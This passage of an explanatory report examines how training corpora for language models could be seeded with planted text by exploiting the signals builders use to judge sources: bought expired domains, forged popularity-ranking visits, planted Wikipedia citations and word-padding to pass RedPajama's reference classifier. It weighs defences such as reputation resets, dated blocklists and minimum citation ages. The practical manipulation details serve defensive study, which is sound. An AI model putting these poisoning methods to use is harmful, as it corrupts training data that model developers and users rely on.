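Lauinger and colleagues found that more than 20% of .com domains were deleted each year and that new owners registered 10% of those the same day. A later study, *From Deletion to Re-Registration* (Lauinger, Buyukkayhan and colleagues, 2018), found that 9.5% of deleted domains were re-registered within the same second. The network security company Infoblox counted about 50,400 re-registrations a day under generic top-level domains in the first half of 2026, nearly a fifth of all new registrations there.

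### What the buyer gets

Suppose the flour mill closes and its domain lapses, but the three bakeries never remove their links. Common Crawl's graph identifies sites by name and does not record who owns them. If the crawler finds the bakeries' links, that release will include edges to the mill's domain, even if the domain has no website. The domain therefore keeps its harmonic centrality while offline, and whoever buys it starts with that score and the deeper crawling that comes with it. Links to pages that disappeared with the old site still count.

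Allowlists and news ratings also identify sites by name, so a domain's new owner keeps its entries until somebody revises them. *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (2019) explains that some search engines favour old domains because users eventually detect spam pages. A buyer who acquires a domain before it is deleted keeps its creation date, so a rule that holds back newly registered domains won't affect it.

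*Zombies in Alternate Realities* (Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and Sommese, 2026) measured how often this leftover trust occurs in other systems. Maven Central, a public store of Java software, lets people publish under a domain's name after proving once that they control it. For 15% of these names, the domain had since expired or changed owner. For website security certificates, which have an end date, the figure was only 2.7% among newly created domains. One system that links domains to cryptocurrency wallets avoids the problem by checking ownership at every use. A corpus builder's allowlist has the same weakness as Maven Central if nobody rechecks its entries.

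### Lapsed domains in image datasets

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known study of what a domain buyer could do to training data. It examined datasets of captioned or labeled images. The dataset publishers distributed lists of image addresses, and each user downloaded the images separately, so anyone who bought a lapsed domain on a list could replace its images years after the dataset came out.

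The share of images on lapsed domains ranged from 0.09% in a dataset from 2023 to 6.48% in one from 2010. It was 0.71% in LAION-400M, which has about 400 million images. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in any of the datasets, or about 41,000 images in LAION-400M. That could have been enough to do harm, since when Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, the model they trained on it misclassified a chosen image in 60% of trials.

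They also looked for signs that somebody had already done this, by searching for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. In a dataset of three million images, they found only one such domain, whose new owner was a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement. They found none in LAION-400M, but they inspected only a few thousand of its 5.6 million domains.

A text crawl is less exposed because Common Crawl stores the pages themselves. Someone who buys the mill's domain in 2026 can't change what the crawler saved in 2019. The buyer can only add text to future crawls, which affects a corpus only if its builders use those crawls.

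Some image datasets have also become safer. Carlini and colleagues recommended publishing a hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file does. Six of the ten datasets they originally studied adopted their checks, but three others released in 2023 had no hashes. Meanwhile, language models have made it much cheaper to fill a lapsed domain with new text.

### Leftovers and auctions

A seeder could look for well-linked names that nobody has re-registered, much as Bertasi set out to do with his own link data in October 2025. But drop-catch services take many attractive names as soon as they are released, so a search of unregistered names finds only those that the services' customers did not want.

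Expired domains have many buyers. The DSAD Newsletter's *How Much Does GoDaddy Make From These Expired Auctions* (2025) tracked $4.5 million of sales in GoDaddy's expired-domain auctions in November 2025, or about $151,000 a day. Domain Name Wire (2026) reported that GoDaddy's whole resale business brought in $129 million in the second quarter of 2026, but that figure doesn't separate expired domains from others.

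Infoblox's *7 million in expired domains fuel a streaming empire* reports what one buyer, which the company calls Sable Squirrel, paid for expired domains. Infoblox traced more than $430,000 spent on about 160 domains, an average of roughly $2,700 each. It estimates a total of more than $7 million by extrapolating to the buyer's other expired domains. The previous owners include news outlets, charities, universities and a French football club. The buyer put half of the domains to use within about five days, for illegal sports streaming, gambling promotion and in some cases malware.

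This shows what people will pay for a domain's history, though it isn't evidence that anyone is seeding training data. At $10 a name, $2,700 would register 270 farm domains for a year. Under PageRank, the expired domain is the better buy only if its old links are worth more than those 270 domains, but under harmonic centrality a single old link from a hub is enough to make it a much better buy.

### Links to domains nobody has owned

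A domain can have incoming links before anyone has registered it. Saric's *We analysed the entire web and found a cybersecurity threat*, in The Conversation, describes a search for links to domains that had never had an owner. He and his colleagues searched only for .com names and found more than 572,000 such domains, according to Schneier (2024), *Exploiting Mistyped URLs*. Most of the links contained typing errors. Others came from website templates whose designers had put in made-up addresses that they expected customers to replace.

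The researchers bought 51 of these domains and found that 88% got more traffic than similar new domains without such links, in some cases ten times as much. They didn't measure link scores, but an unowned domain can already have one, because one link is enough to put it in the crawl graph. If the link is in a popular template, many unrelated sites could link to the domain. The buyer pays about A$10, the ordinary registration price.

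Language models may increase the supply of unregistered domains that have inbound links. Unit 42, a security research team at Palo Alto Networks, asked two models for web addresses connected with 913 brands, and the models invented domains that nobody had registered. Attackers registered some of these domains 18 to 51 days after the team flagged them. If people publish machine-written pages without checking the links, some of the invented domains will enter the crawl graph.

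### Old news sites with new text

Defunct news sites attract buyers because other publications have often linked to them for years. At least 2,500 American newspapers closed between 2005 and mid-2022, according to Twin Cities Business' *Zombie Newspaper Sites Rise from the Grave*. The Ashland Daily Tidings in Oregon shut down in 2023. *The case of the zombie newspaper in Southern Oregon* (Chávez and Haas, 2025) reports that machine-written articles have since taken over its former website.

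Online Journalism Awards' *Kate Knibbs covers the Generative AI Media Muck* summarizes Wired's reporting on an entrepreneur in Serbia who runs more than 2,000 revived sites, including some at the former addresses of the blog The Hairpin, the Hong Kong newspaper Apple Daily and an official Vatican website.

AOL closed The Unofficial Apple Weblog (TUAW) in 2015, and Yahoo sold the domain in 2024 without the archive, according to the Engadget report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Apple Blog TUAW Returns as A.I. Slop*. 404 Media found that the buyer then ran the old articles through a summarizing tool and published the results under the names of real former writers. One of them, Christina Warren, counted more than 1,500 articles under her name.

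Google had already announced policies against expired domain abuse and site reputation abuse in March 2024. It defines expired domain abuse as buying an expired domain and reusing it mainly to push low-value content up the search results, and treats this as spam. According to StealthOptional's *AI Scammers Resurrect Dead Websites to Puppet Authors' Likenesses*, Warren thought a change Google had made would keep the TUAW scheme from working.

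The practice continues, whatever the policy has done to rankings. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Someone Has Brought Cambridge Analytica Back as a Zombie Slop Farm* that the former website of Cambridge Analytica, the firm at the centre of the 2018 Facebook data scandal, is now a machine-written content site. In *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) describe how Brown Brothers Media buys established publications and adds thousands of machine-written articles a month. In 2025 the company claimed 50 million page views a month across its sites. Its owners want readers from Google, but a crawler would collect the same pages, and a seeder could copy the method.

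### Resetting a reputation

A builder can treat a re-registered domain as a new site by giving no credit for links older than the domain's current creation date. This rule also covers domains that had links before anyone owned them. Common Crawl has published link graphs since 2017, so a builder can check whether a link already appeared in a release from before the creation date.

The reset requires a creation date for every domain. Registries must publish these dates for generic top-level domains, but many country registries don't. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025), a paper on protecting websites from lapsed suppliers, suggests inferring registrations from stored DNS lookups where official records are missing.

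This rule misses sales without a lapse, such as the TUAW sale and any auction held before deletion, because the creation date stays the same. Infoblox found that most of Sable Squirrel's purchases went through GoDaddy, which auctions expired names before deleting them, so the rule might well miss much of the best-documented buying. Checking for a change in the owner's name doesn't help much either, since many owners use privacy services that hide it.

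The reset also penalizes honest owners. Someone who misses the renewal emails and later re-registers the same name loses every old link. Two domains in Carlini and colleagues' check looked as if they had new owners, but their records had only lapsed. A new owner may also have a good reason to want an old name. *Used domain names are valuable*, from the Dutch registry SIDN, gives the example of a business in the same line of work. A reset is milder than a ban because these owners can earn new links, but it also discards old links that the linking sites' owners would still endorse.

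Stricter checks can detect some sales, but they do more harm to careless owners. *DomainHarvester* (2024) describes a method for building an allowlist that drops a domain if its server changes, its security certificate has ever expired, or some of the links to it disappear. These rules may suit a short list of very safe sites, but as a general test of reputation they would penalize a small newspaper for moving to a cheaper hosting company.

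### Comparing old and new content

A builder can also compare a site's recent pages with earlier captures and look for a sudden change in subject, language or style. This needs no registration data, so it can reveal a sale that left the creation date unchanged. It needs enough old pages to compare, and a domain registered for the first time has none.

Changes to a domain's content are very common. Within five months of LAION-400M's release, 4.1 million of its 5.6 million domains hosted at least one image that had changed, and Carlini and colleagues found nothing malicious in the few thousand domains they inspected. Their test was sensitive to small changes in images, so it doesn't give an error rate for text, but the result is still a reason not to treat every change as suspicious. A filter that did so would mistake a bakery becoming a café, or a blogger switching from English to Welsh, for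 a change of owner.

A buyer can also avoid a sudden change in content. The new Cambridge Analytica site publishes mostly about data, privacy and AI, which fits the old name, and TUAW's buyer imitated the site's archive. Sometimes the archive is for sale too. When the website of the bankrupt Santa Barbara News-Press went to auction, a bidder planned to resell both the domain names and the contents, according to the Santa Barbara Independent.

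### Matching scores to the date of the text

Training corpora mix pages captured many years apart, so one domain may contribute text from two different owners. A corpus builder could give each page its domain's score from the month of capture, so that a page written in 2026 doesn't receive a score from 2019. A buyer would still benefit if the domain kept its old links, because it would also score high in the 2026 link graph.

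Dates are more useful when combined with a reset or a blocklist. Suppose a newspaper published 1,000 pages before it closed in 2022, and a buyer added 500 seeded pages in 2024. The corpus builder admits only well-linked domains and removes anything on a blocklist.

| Rule | Admitted if the domain was re-registered | Admitted if it was sold without a lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Newest link score for every page | 1,000 old, 500 seeded | 1,000 old, 500 seeded |
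| Reset for the whole domain | None | 1,000 old, 500 seeded |
| Reset only for pages captured after the creation date | 1,000 old | 1,000 old, 500 seeded |
| Blocklist entry without a date | None | None |
| Blocklist entry dated to the takeover | 1,000 old | 1,000 old |

Dates let the builder keep the newspaper's old pages and exclude the new ones, provided the builder knows roughly when the takeover happened. Without dates, the newspaper's own reporting can be excluded because of what a later owner did with the domain. Monthly scores penalize the early pages of a site that became well known later, and they aren't available from Common Crawl's own graphs for captures before 2017. For those years, a builder could try the older graphs that researchers at the University of Mannheim extracted from the same crawls.

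The last two rows of the table also depend on somebody finding the site. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that Brown Brothers Media started deleting large amounts of content when the two Futurism journalists asked questions, and had halted publishing by the end of September 2026. Deleting an article from a website doesn't delete the copy in a crawl archive, so a builder using older captures would still need a dated blocklist entry to keep those articles out.

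## Web popularity rankings as a source signal

Links to a site can outlast it by years, which is why people buy expired domains. Most popularity rankings use more recent evidence, such as how many people visited a site over the past day or month. A corpus builder can download several of these rankings for free and use one as an allowlist or to weight sources.

### What each ranking counts

Alexa, an Amazon subsidiary, published the best-known ranking from 2008. It counted visits by people who had installed a browser extension. Alexa claimed to have millions of users across many extensions, but in *Tranco*, Le Pochat, Van Goethem and colleagues (2018) found only Alexa's own extension reporting visits and estimated that it had at most a million users. Site owners could also pay for Certify, a script that reported their visitors to Alexa directly. Amazon closed the service in May 2022 but kept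 updating the downloadable list until August 2023, according to Tranco's *Methodology*.

Five rankings remain in common use.

| Ranking | What it counts | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco Umbrella | Internet addresses that look up a name through Cisco's servers | One million names in order |
| Majestic | Networks hosting a page that links to the site | One million sites in order |
| Cloudflare Radar | Estimated users who look up a domain through Cloudflare's servers | Top 100 in order, the rest of the top million in bands |
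| Farsight | Lookups that participating organizations' servers can't answer from stored results | One million domains in order |
| Chrome UX Report (CrUX) | Page loads by Chrome users | About 18 million sites in bands (June 2023) |

A lookup is a request to the domain name system for a server's address. Any software can make one, so Umbrella's list includes names that no reader types on purpose, such as google.conm. When Le Pochat and colleagues tried every name on the list in May 2018, only 49% returned a normal page.

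Majestic scores a site by the number of blocks of 256 neighbouring internet addresses that host at least one page linking to the site. The score doesn't count visits, so it is closer to in-degree than to popularity.

CrUX comes closest to counting readers, but it counts only some of them. According to Google's *CrUX methodology*, it covers Chrome users on desktop computers and Android who share usage statistics and sync their browsing history without a passphrase. It leaves out Chrome on iPhones and other browsers such as Microsoft Edge. To be included, a site must also be open to search engines and reach an undisclosed minimum number of visitors.

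### How Tranco merges the lists

The rankings disagree widely. In 2018, Alexa, Umbrella, Majestic and a fourth list, Quantcast, together contained 2.82 million sites, but only about 70,000 were on all four. Le Pochat and colleagues therefore created Tranco, a merged ranking that now combines the five in the table over the past 30 days. Each day, a domain at rank *r* on a list earns 1/*r* points, and Tranco gives it nothing for a list it is not on:

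score = Σ 1/*r*, over all lists and all 30 days.

Suppose a domain is 1,000th on Majestic for the whole month and absent from the other four lists. Its score is 30 × 1/1,000, or 0.03. A domain that is 5,000th on all five lists gets 5 × 30 × 1/5,000, which is also 0.03. A domain can therefore get into Tranco with a high enough rank on just one list. Users who want more protection can create a custom version that excludes domains found on only one list.

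When a ranking is published in bands, Tranco assigns every site in a band the geometric mean of the band's limits as its rank. Sites in CrUX's 1 to 1,000 band get rank 32, and those in its 1,000 to 5,000 band get rank 2,236. A site that moves from 1,001st to 1,000th in CrUX therefore earns about 70 times as many points from that list.

Merging popularity lists makes the ranking much steadier. Less than 0.6% of the original version, which combined four lists, changed each day, compared with about a tenth of Umbrella's list and half of Alexa's.

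### Which rankings match real traffic

Ruth, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Toppling Top Lists*, compared the rankings with request logs from Cloudflare, which served about a quarter of top sites. They measured traffic in seven ways, including total requests, front-page requests and unique visitor IP addresses. For each ranking, they compared the listed sites that Cloudflare served with the same number of Cloudflare's busiest sites.

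They reported the overlap as a Jaccard index, which is the number of sites in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Because the two sets are the same size, an index of *J* means that they share a fraction 2*J*/(1 + *J*) of their sites.

| Ranking | Jaccard index | Share of sites in common |
|---|---|---|
| CrUX | 0.23–0.43 | 37–60% |
| Umbrella | 0.17–0.29 | 29–45% |
| Alexa | 0.13–0.19 | 23–32% |
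| Majestic | 0.13–0.15 | 23–26% |

CrUX did best on all seven measures. Its overlap with them is about as high as anyone could expect, since the measures' overlap indices with one another were only 0.28 to 0.82. CrUX also had fewer large ranking errors. Of the sites checked in Alexa's top 10,000, 27% belonged at least two size bands lower (most of them beyond the top 100,000), compared with 1% for CrUX.

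Tranco was more accurate than some of the lists it combined and less accurate than others, but it has since dropped Alexa and added CrUX, so it may now be more accurate. The comparison is also limited because none of the ten busiest sites used Cloudflare and all the data came from February 2022.

### Popularity in training corpora

No one has yet shown that selecting sources by popularity improves a trained language model. No major training corpus appears to use a top-million list as a filter, and the outside signals that Ostendorff found in production pipelines do not include traffic.

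The nearest example is *ClueWeb22* (2022), the research snapshot in which Yu and colleagues simulated their crawlers. Its builders used links, the domain, the text and the page's structure to predict how likely each page was to satisfy someone who clicked on it in search results. They chose pages from the regularly visited part of the web using this prediction, then added 8 billion pages drawn at random from a less visited group. The prediction applies to individual pages, unlike a site-wide rank. Yu and colleagues didn't compare popular pages with unpopular ones.

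One comparison of text quality scores provides little evidence that popular pages have better text. *Document Quality Scoring for Web Crawling* (2025) scored ClueWeb22's most visited English pages and two collections from OWS, an open web crawl whose builders had removed malicious addresses and spam. The score distribution for the popular pages was closer to that of one OWS collection than the two OWS distributions were to each other. If popularity were a strong sign of good text, the popular pages' scores should have stood out. But the study trained no language model, and a quality classifier may miss differences that matter in training.

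A top-million allowlist would also exclude most domains on the web. Common Crawl's August 2026 pages came from 33.1 million registered domains, so the list could admit at most 3% of them, though probably a much larger share of the text. Some of the excluded sites would be useful, since search engines return them as relevant results even though few people visit them. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) found that 21.2% of the domains in ordinary search results were outside Umbrella's top million, as were 23.3% of those cited in Google's AI Overviews.

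Rankings are also least reliable for small sites, about which corpus builders have the least other evidence. The 10,000 most popular sites receive about 70–80% of web traffic, according to *On the Centralization and Regionalization of the Web* (2024), which leaves little traffic to distinguish millions of others. Alexa warned that ranks below 100,000 weren't statistically meaningful. Cloudflare used separate models for the top 100 and the top million because one model couldn't easily handle both, according to Martinho and Zejnilovic in *Goodbye, Alexa. Hello, Cloudflare Radar Domain Rankings*. It didn't order sites within its popularity bands because the data couldn't support a finer ranking.

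### What popularity measures badly

Specialist text has few readers, and much of it is deep inside a site. Garg and colleagues conclude that the mathematical and astronomical pages they wanted were mostly on hosts that Common Crawl had already found but hadn't crawled deeply enough. A university's popularity rank would not have shown which of its pages were worth fetching. The share of relevant pages in their astronomy crawl was 82 times that in a general web sample.

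A global ranking also favours widely spoken languages. A newspaper read by all 50,000 speakers of a language could still rank below a minor English site. CrUX publishes separate lists for each country, which would make comparisons fairer, but only 150 countries, or 63.3%, have lists of at least 10,000 sites. Small countries and those where fewer people use Chrome have shorter lists. Ruth and colleagues found that all the rankings except CrUX matched Chrome's data poorly in Japan, while Umbrella and Majestic did best in the United States.

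Popularity rankings are more likely to miss some kinds of popular sites than others. Among the 100,000 busiest domains in Cloudflare's logs, government sites had 17.6 times the odds of appearing in Tranco that other sites had. Blogs had only about half the odds of other sites of appearing in Majestic and in Umbrella, so a corpus builder who used either of those two lists would lose some widely read blogs.

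On platforms with many authors, a site's rank depends on whether the ranking treats the platform as one site or many. Radar combines all the blogs on blogspot.com, so a new blog gets the platform's rank. CrUX lists each host separately, so the same blog needs enough visitors of its own to be listed.

High traffic doesn't make a site reliable. *Before & After* (2024) tracked the available Tranco ranks of 461 misinformation sites from June 2021 to June 2023. Their median rank worsened by 42%, but the median for a group of real news sites also worsened by 35%, so the misinformation sites lost little ground by comparison. Popular sites can also pose security risks. In May 2018, Google's Safe Browsing service flagged 2,162 domains on Majestic's list, mostly for malware, while the security service Quad9 was exempting every domain on that list from blocking.

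### Forged visits

Le Pochat and colleagues tried to move their own test domains up the rankings.

| Target | Method | Best reported result | Money spent or needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | One forged visit through the extension | In the top million | None |
| Alexa | 12 forged visits | Rank 370,461 | None |
| Alexa Certify | Up to 16,000 forged requests a day | Rank 28,798 | $19.99 a month |
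| Umbrella | Lookups from 1,000 addresses | About rank 200,000 | Under $1 |
| Majestic | Links bought over two and a half months | In the top million | $500 |

Small samples made the traffic rankings easy to manipulate. Alexa extrapolated from its panel to all web users, so one forged visit counted as many. Le Pochat and colleagues estimated that 1,000 page views would have been enough for rank 10,000. Only a fifth of their browser extension profiles produced a ranking, perhaps because Alexa discarded some data, but they could create unlimited new profiles. Alexa also ranked a domain that didn't exist. For Umbrella, they got new IP addresses by repeatedly restarting a rented cloud server, which cost less than $1 per 10,000 addresses.

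Tranco was harder to manipulate than the four lists it originally combined, but manipulating those took almost no effort. To reach the same rank in Tranco as on a single list, a forger had to manipulate all four equally. Getting into Tranco's top million was easier. In October 2018, a domain that appeared on only one list needed to hold rank 332,778 for 30 days or reach rank 11,091 for one day. About 1,000 forged page views would have been enough to reach rank 11,091 on Alexa, whereas a single view had been enough to enter Alexa's own top million. A month near rank 200,000 on Umbrella would also have put a domain in Tranco's top million, and the IP addresses needed would have cost a few dollars.

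These prices are from 2018, and Alexa has since shut down, but lookup counts can still be manipulated. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that in autumn 2025, domains used to control Aisuru, a network of hundreds of thousands of hacked routers and cameras, reached first place in Cloudflare's ranking, ahead of Google and Amazon. CyberScoop attributes the top place to Kimwolf, an offshoot of Aisuru. In 2022, Cloudflare had described the ranking as an estimate of how many people use a domain. After the botnet domains reached the top, its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said that the ranking simply measured lookup volume, and that the attackers might have been trying to influence it while also attacking the lookup service. Cloudflare hid the domains and promised a smarter ranking.

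Under Tranco's rule, a week in first place on Cloudflare's list alone is worth 7 points, about as much as a month in 21st place on all five lists. Counting distinct users instead of lookups might not have helped much, since the hacked devices were on many networks. Cloudflare's *From .com to .anything* introduced a score that accounts for the number of separate clients, and .su, the ending most of the control domains used, also ranked first on that score. However, Cloudflare attributed the most popular .su names to an online game, so the botnet may not have caused that result.

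AI agents make popularity harder to measure, even when nobody is trying to manipulate the rankings. Cloudflare's *Spotlight* for November 2026 features personal agents that browsed and shopped over the Black Friday weekend. An agent running on a company's server can add to a site's lookups, but it should not affect CrUX unless it uses the Chrome browser of someone whose visits Google counts. It is not clear how much agents have already changed the rankings.

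CrUX is probably the hardest of these rankings to forge, because it counts only visits from Chrome users who meet Google's conditions. Le Pochat and colleagues couldn't test this, since Google only began publishing ranks in 2021. A seeder could still buy advertisements to bring in real Chrome users, whom a filter for automated traffic isn't meant to exclude.

### Visits compared with links

Faking links took more money and time than faking visits, but the effect lasted longer. The forged Alexa ranks disappeared after a day, and Umbrella counted a day's lookups for two days. On Majestic, the test domain stayed in the ranking for more than two months after the researchers stopped paying for links. Cheap links were enough because Majestic gives them the same weight as good ones. The researchers also found 1,041 pages, many of them on wikis, where they could create links for free by adding a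 web address to the page's URL. Majestic's crawler accepted these links, which would keep counting until the site owners changed their sites' settings.

A seeder rarely knows when a corpus builder will download a ranking, so to be dependable, they have to keep forging visits for months. At 2018 prices for forging visits in the Umbrella ranking, that would still cost much less than $500. Forged visits are also harder for the builder to investigate than forged links, because anyone can look up the pages that link to a suspicious site, while the records of its visits belong to the company that publishes the ranking.

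## Citation by Wikipedia as a credential

A Wikipedia citation is at least weak evidence that somebody thought a page worth citing, because one person added the link and other editors left it there. Visits to a website need nobody's approval, which is one reason they are so easy to forge. Corpus builders have either collected the cited pages themselves or trained a classifier on a sample of them and kept any page on the web that resembles the sample. Both methods could be described as filtering by Wikipedia's references, but only the first requires a page to have a citation.

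### Collecting the pages that Wikipedia cites

For *MegaWika 2*, Barham, May and Van Durme (2025) collected web pages cited in Wikipedia editions in 50 languages. They found 172 million web citations and tried to download every source, with a limit of ten seconds per page. After they discarded texts of fewer than 100 words, which often came from missing or paywalled pages, 63 million citations with text remained. They built the dataset mainly for research on fact-checking and report writing, but they also hope it will help with training language models.

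The citations contained 87 million different URLs, of which only 1.4 million (1.6%) were also in FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb. The true overlap is probably somewhat larger, because Barham and colleagues didn't standardize the URLs before comparing them. FineWeb-Edu is in English, while two thirds of the web citations come from other language editions of Wikipedia. Even so, collecting cited pages would mostly add text that a corpus like FineWeb-Edu lacks.

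The 63 million texts wouldn't add very much, though. At an assumed 1,000 tokens each, they would hold 63 billion tokens, less than half a percent of a 14-trillion-token training set. A classifier can use the same citations to find far more text.

### A classifier trained on cited pages

The best-known case is Meta's LLaMA family of models. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model to tell pages that Wikipedia used as references from random web pages. They applied it to five Common Crawl releases and discarded every page it didn't classify as a reference. The remaining pages supplied 67% of the training mix.

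The LLaMA paper gives few details of the classifier, so Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024) had to fill them in when they rebuilt the corpus as an open dataset in *RedPajama*. They extracted 38 million URLs from English Wikipedia, downloaded 300,000 of the pages and used them to train a classifier with fastText, a fast and simple text-classification tool. They removed every Common Crawl page that scored below 0.25, a threshold they chose because it left about as much Common Crawl text as LLaMA had used. This left 878 billion tokens.

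This classifier looks at single words and ignores their order. In effect, each word has a weight, which is higher if the word is more typical of cited pages. With *m* as the average weight of the words on a page, the score is

1 / (1 + exp(−*m*)).

A score of 0.25 corresponds to an *m* of about −1.1. A seeded page of 300 words with an average weight of −2 would score 0.12. Adding 129 words with an average weight of 1 would raise its score just over the threshold. The classifier also gives "the mill sued the bakery" and "the bakery sued the mill" the same score, since both contain the same words.

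A seeder therefore doesn't need a citation to pass this filter, and a citation wouldn't help. The classifier may reject the flour mill's page of opening hours even if Wikipedia's article on a village cites it, and may accept the uncited rye-bread page because it reads like a newspaper feature. A seeder can also study real examples, since Together AI, the company behind RedPajama, publishes the classifier's scores with a later version of the dataset, along with sample code that applies the 0.25 rule.

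### How it compares with other filters

Weber and colleagues trained models with 468 million parameters on 100 billion tokens from each of 19 datasets. The table shows six of them. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.

| Training pages | Average benchmark score | Perplexity on The Pile |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama's original Common Crawl text, with the reference classifier | 35.6 | 18.7 |
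| Nine crawls, with the classifier and simple text rules | 35.8 | 18.5 |
| The same, with extra rules against repetition | 35.9 | 19.8 |
| One 2023 crawl, unfiltered | 36.4 | 19.7 |
| The same crawl, with standard text rules and near-duplicates removed | 37.6 | 24.9 |
| RefinedWeb | 37.9 | 19.1 |

All three datasets that used the reference classifier had lower benchmark scores than the unfiltered crawl. But two of them had the lowest perplexities on The Pile of all 19 datasets, perhaps because The Pile has a lot of formal writing, which the classifier scores highly. No pair of runs differed only in the classifier, so the low benchmark scores may have other causes, such as the choice of crawls.

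More recent pipelines mostly take their examples of good text from sources other than the pages Wikipedia cites. None of the ten classifiers that Ostendorff tested was trained on those pages. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes experiments with several classifiers, including one trained on pages that an earlier Llama model had judged against written requirements. Li and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison. In their test, a classifier trained on Wikipedia's own articles, rather than the pages they cite, did much worse than one trained on instructions and forum answers.

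Newer classifiers can still give higher scores to text in an encyclopedic style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. They scored both versions with three classifiers for educational value. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49 out of 5, and the other two rose by more. At a threshold of 3, roughly 5% to 7% of pages went from rejected to accepted, depending on the classifier. Some of that gain may be deserved, since a rewrite can also remove clutter, but a seeder can write in the same style from the start with no extra effort.

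### How good the references are

Wikipedia's editors keep a "perennial sources list" of sources whose reliability they have repeatedly discussed. They rate each source as generally reliable, no consensus, generally unreliable, deprecated or blacklisted. Ratings in the first three categories depend on the context. Editors should normally avoid deprecated sources, and the blacklist is for sites that people have persistently spammed.

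These ratings are about whether an encyclopedia should cite a source, not whether a language model should be trained on it. Wikipedia itself is rated generally unreliable, and so is arXiv, the archive of scientific papers that many corpora include as a curated source.

*Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Myung et al., 2023) tracked references in English Wikipedia from 2010 to 2020. Among sentences that a classifier flagged as needing a citation, the share without one fell by about 20 percentage points. Deprecated and blacklisted sources stayed below 1% of references throughout.

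The second result is less reassuring than it looks because the list was short. In September 2021 it covered 356 domains, and only 54 of them were deprecated or blacklisted. The share of articles citing at least one of those 54 fell from 0.95% before the list began in 2018 to 0.17% in March 2022. But the share citing any of 791 domains on an outside list of fake, misleading and satirical news sites was 0.65% both times. Editors evidently remove sources they have rated as bad, but a new manufactured site has no rating. Outside ratings may not be a good substitute, since *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (2024) found that the Iffy index corresponds only loosely with Wikipedia's list.

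### Other language editions

Most editions have no such list. *A Comparative Study of Reference Reliability in Multiple Language Editions of Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Saez-Trumper and colleagues, 2023) found one in only 12 editions, and editors were actively maintaining only six of those. The study counted 1,156 domains on the English list, compared with 211 on the Chinese, 60 on the Russian and 51 on the Swedish.

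Sources that English Wikipedia editors have ruled out are common in other language editions. The Russian newspaper site lenta.ru is on the English blacklist but appears often in Russian and Armenian articles, and 181 editions cite the Daily Mail, which English editors have deprecated. Some of this reflects real disagreement about which sources deserve trust, and some probably comes from translation. Among articles that cite a deprecated or blacklisted source, translations make up 73% in Uzbek and 58% in Hebrew, but less than 5% in several large editions. Translation can therefore carry a bad link from an English article into a small edition with few people to check it.

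A corpus builder who accepts citations from every edition relies mostly on editors who have no shared list of bad sources. Accepting only citations from the English edition would avoid this but would also exclude sources that only a local edition is likely to cite.

### What a citation leaves open

A Wikipedia article can cite a page to show what its publisher claims, without endorsing the claim. An article about a conspiracy theorist may link to the theorist's own site, and editors sometimes cite deprecated sources in this way. A list of cited URLs doesn't separate these links from links to trusted evidence. Removing deprecated and blacklisted domains would help, but only for sites that editors have rated.

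The link may also no longer lead to the page the editor read. Barham and colleagues estimate that about 25% of the cited URLs can still be scraped, or could until recently. The other 75% is an upper limit on the share of dead links, because paywalls and CAPTCHAs also stop scrapers.

### How long a planted link lasts

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, so a seeder needs only time to add a citation. The important question is how long the citation will stay. Baigutanova and colleagues measured the time between the addition and removal of English Wikipedia links to sources that ended up deprecated or blacklisted. In the year before a source got its rating, the median was 146 days, and a quarter of the links lasted longer than 248 days. In the year after, the median was 45 days, and a quarter lasted longer than 176 days.

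The earlier figures are closer to a seeder's situation, since a new site has no rating. They may still be too low, because links that were never removed have no measured lifespan. They could also be too high, because most of these links probably came from ordinary editors, and clumsy advertising may be removed faster. Wikipedia's bots undo some suspicious edits, but the study doesn't measure how quickly they catch planted links.

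The spam blacklist stops people from saving new links to a listed domain, but a seeder can get around it by using another domain. If Common Crawl fetches the article while a planted link is up, the link may also raise the site's link score.

The Pravda network, a large propaganda operation that republishes pro-Kremlin material, has been linked to from many Wikipedia pages. DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst found 1,907 links to 162 of the network's sites on 1,672 pages in 44 languages (DFRLab, *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, 2025). Russian Wikipedia had 922 of the links, Ukrainian 580 and English 133. The links were there even though a French government agency had exposed the network the year before. The network was still active in March 2026, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026).

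It is less clear who added the links. DFRLab sees signs of strategy in sudden bursts of new links and in similar biographies across languages. But most of the links led to crimea-news.com, an early site in the network, and editors who wanted a source for a local event could have found it through an ordinary search. The count also doesn't distinguish links that support a claim from links that only report one.

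The harm to a corpus would depend on how its builder used the citations. The 1,907 links are about one for every 90,000 web citations in MegaWika 2, so admitting only the cited pages would bring in very little from the network, but admitting every page of a cited site would bring in all 162 sites. The links would hardly affect a classifier like RedPajama's. If 133 of RedPajama's 38 million English URLs had led to the network, a random sample of 300,000 would have contained about one of them. The network's uncited pages could still pass that classifier if they read enough like news.

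### Dated snapshots and a minimum age

Wikimedia, the foundation that hosts Wikipedia, publishes a full copy of each edition about twice a month. If a corpus builder takes the citations from one dated copy, links added later don't count. The builder should save that copy, because Wikimedia deletes old ones after a few months. Someone planting links who doesn't know the date in advance has to keep them up continuously, but a link added the day before the copy counts as much as one that has been there for ten years.

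Requiring a minimum age for citations fixes this. Each article's history records when a link was added, so a corpus builder could accept only citations that have survived for, say, 180 days. Suppose a seeder adds one link a day for several years, and every link has the same constant daily chance of removal, set to match the medians above.

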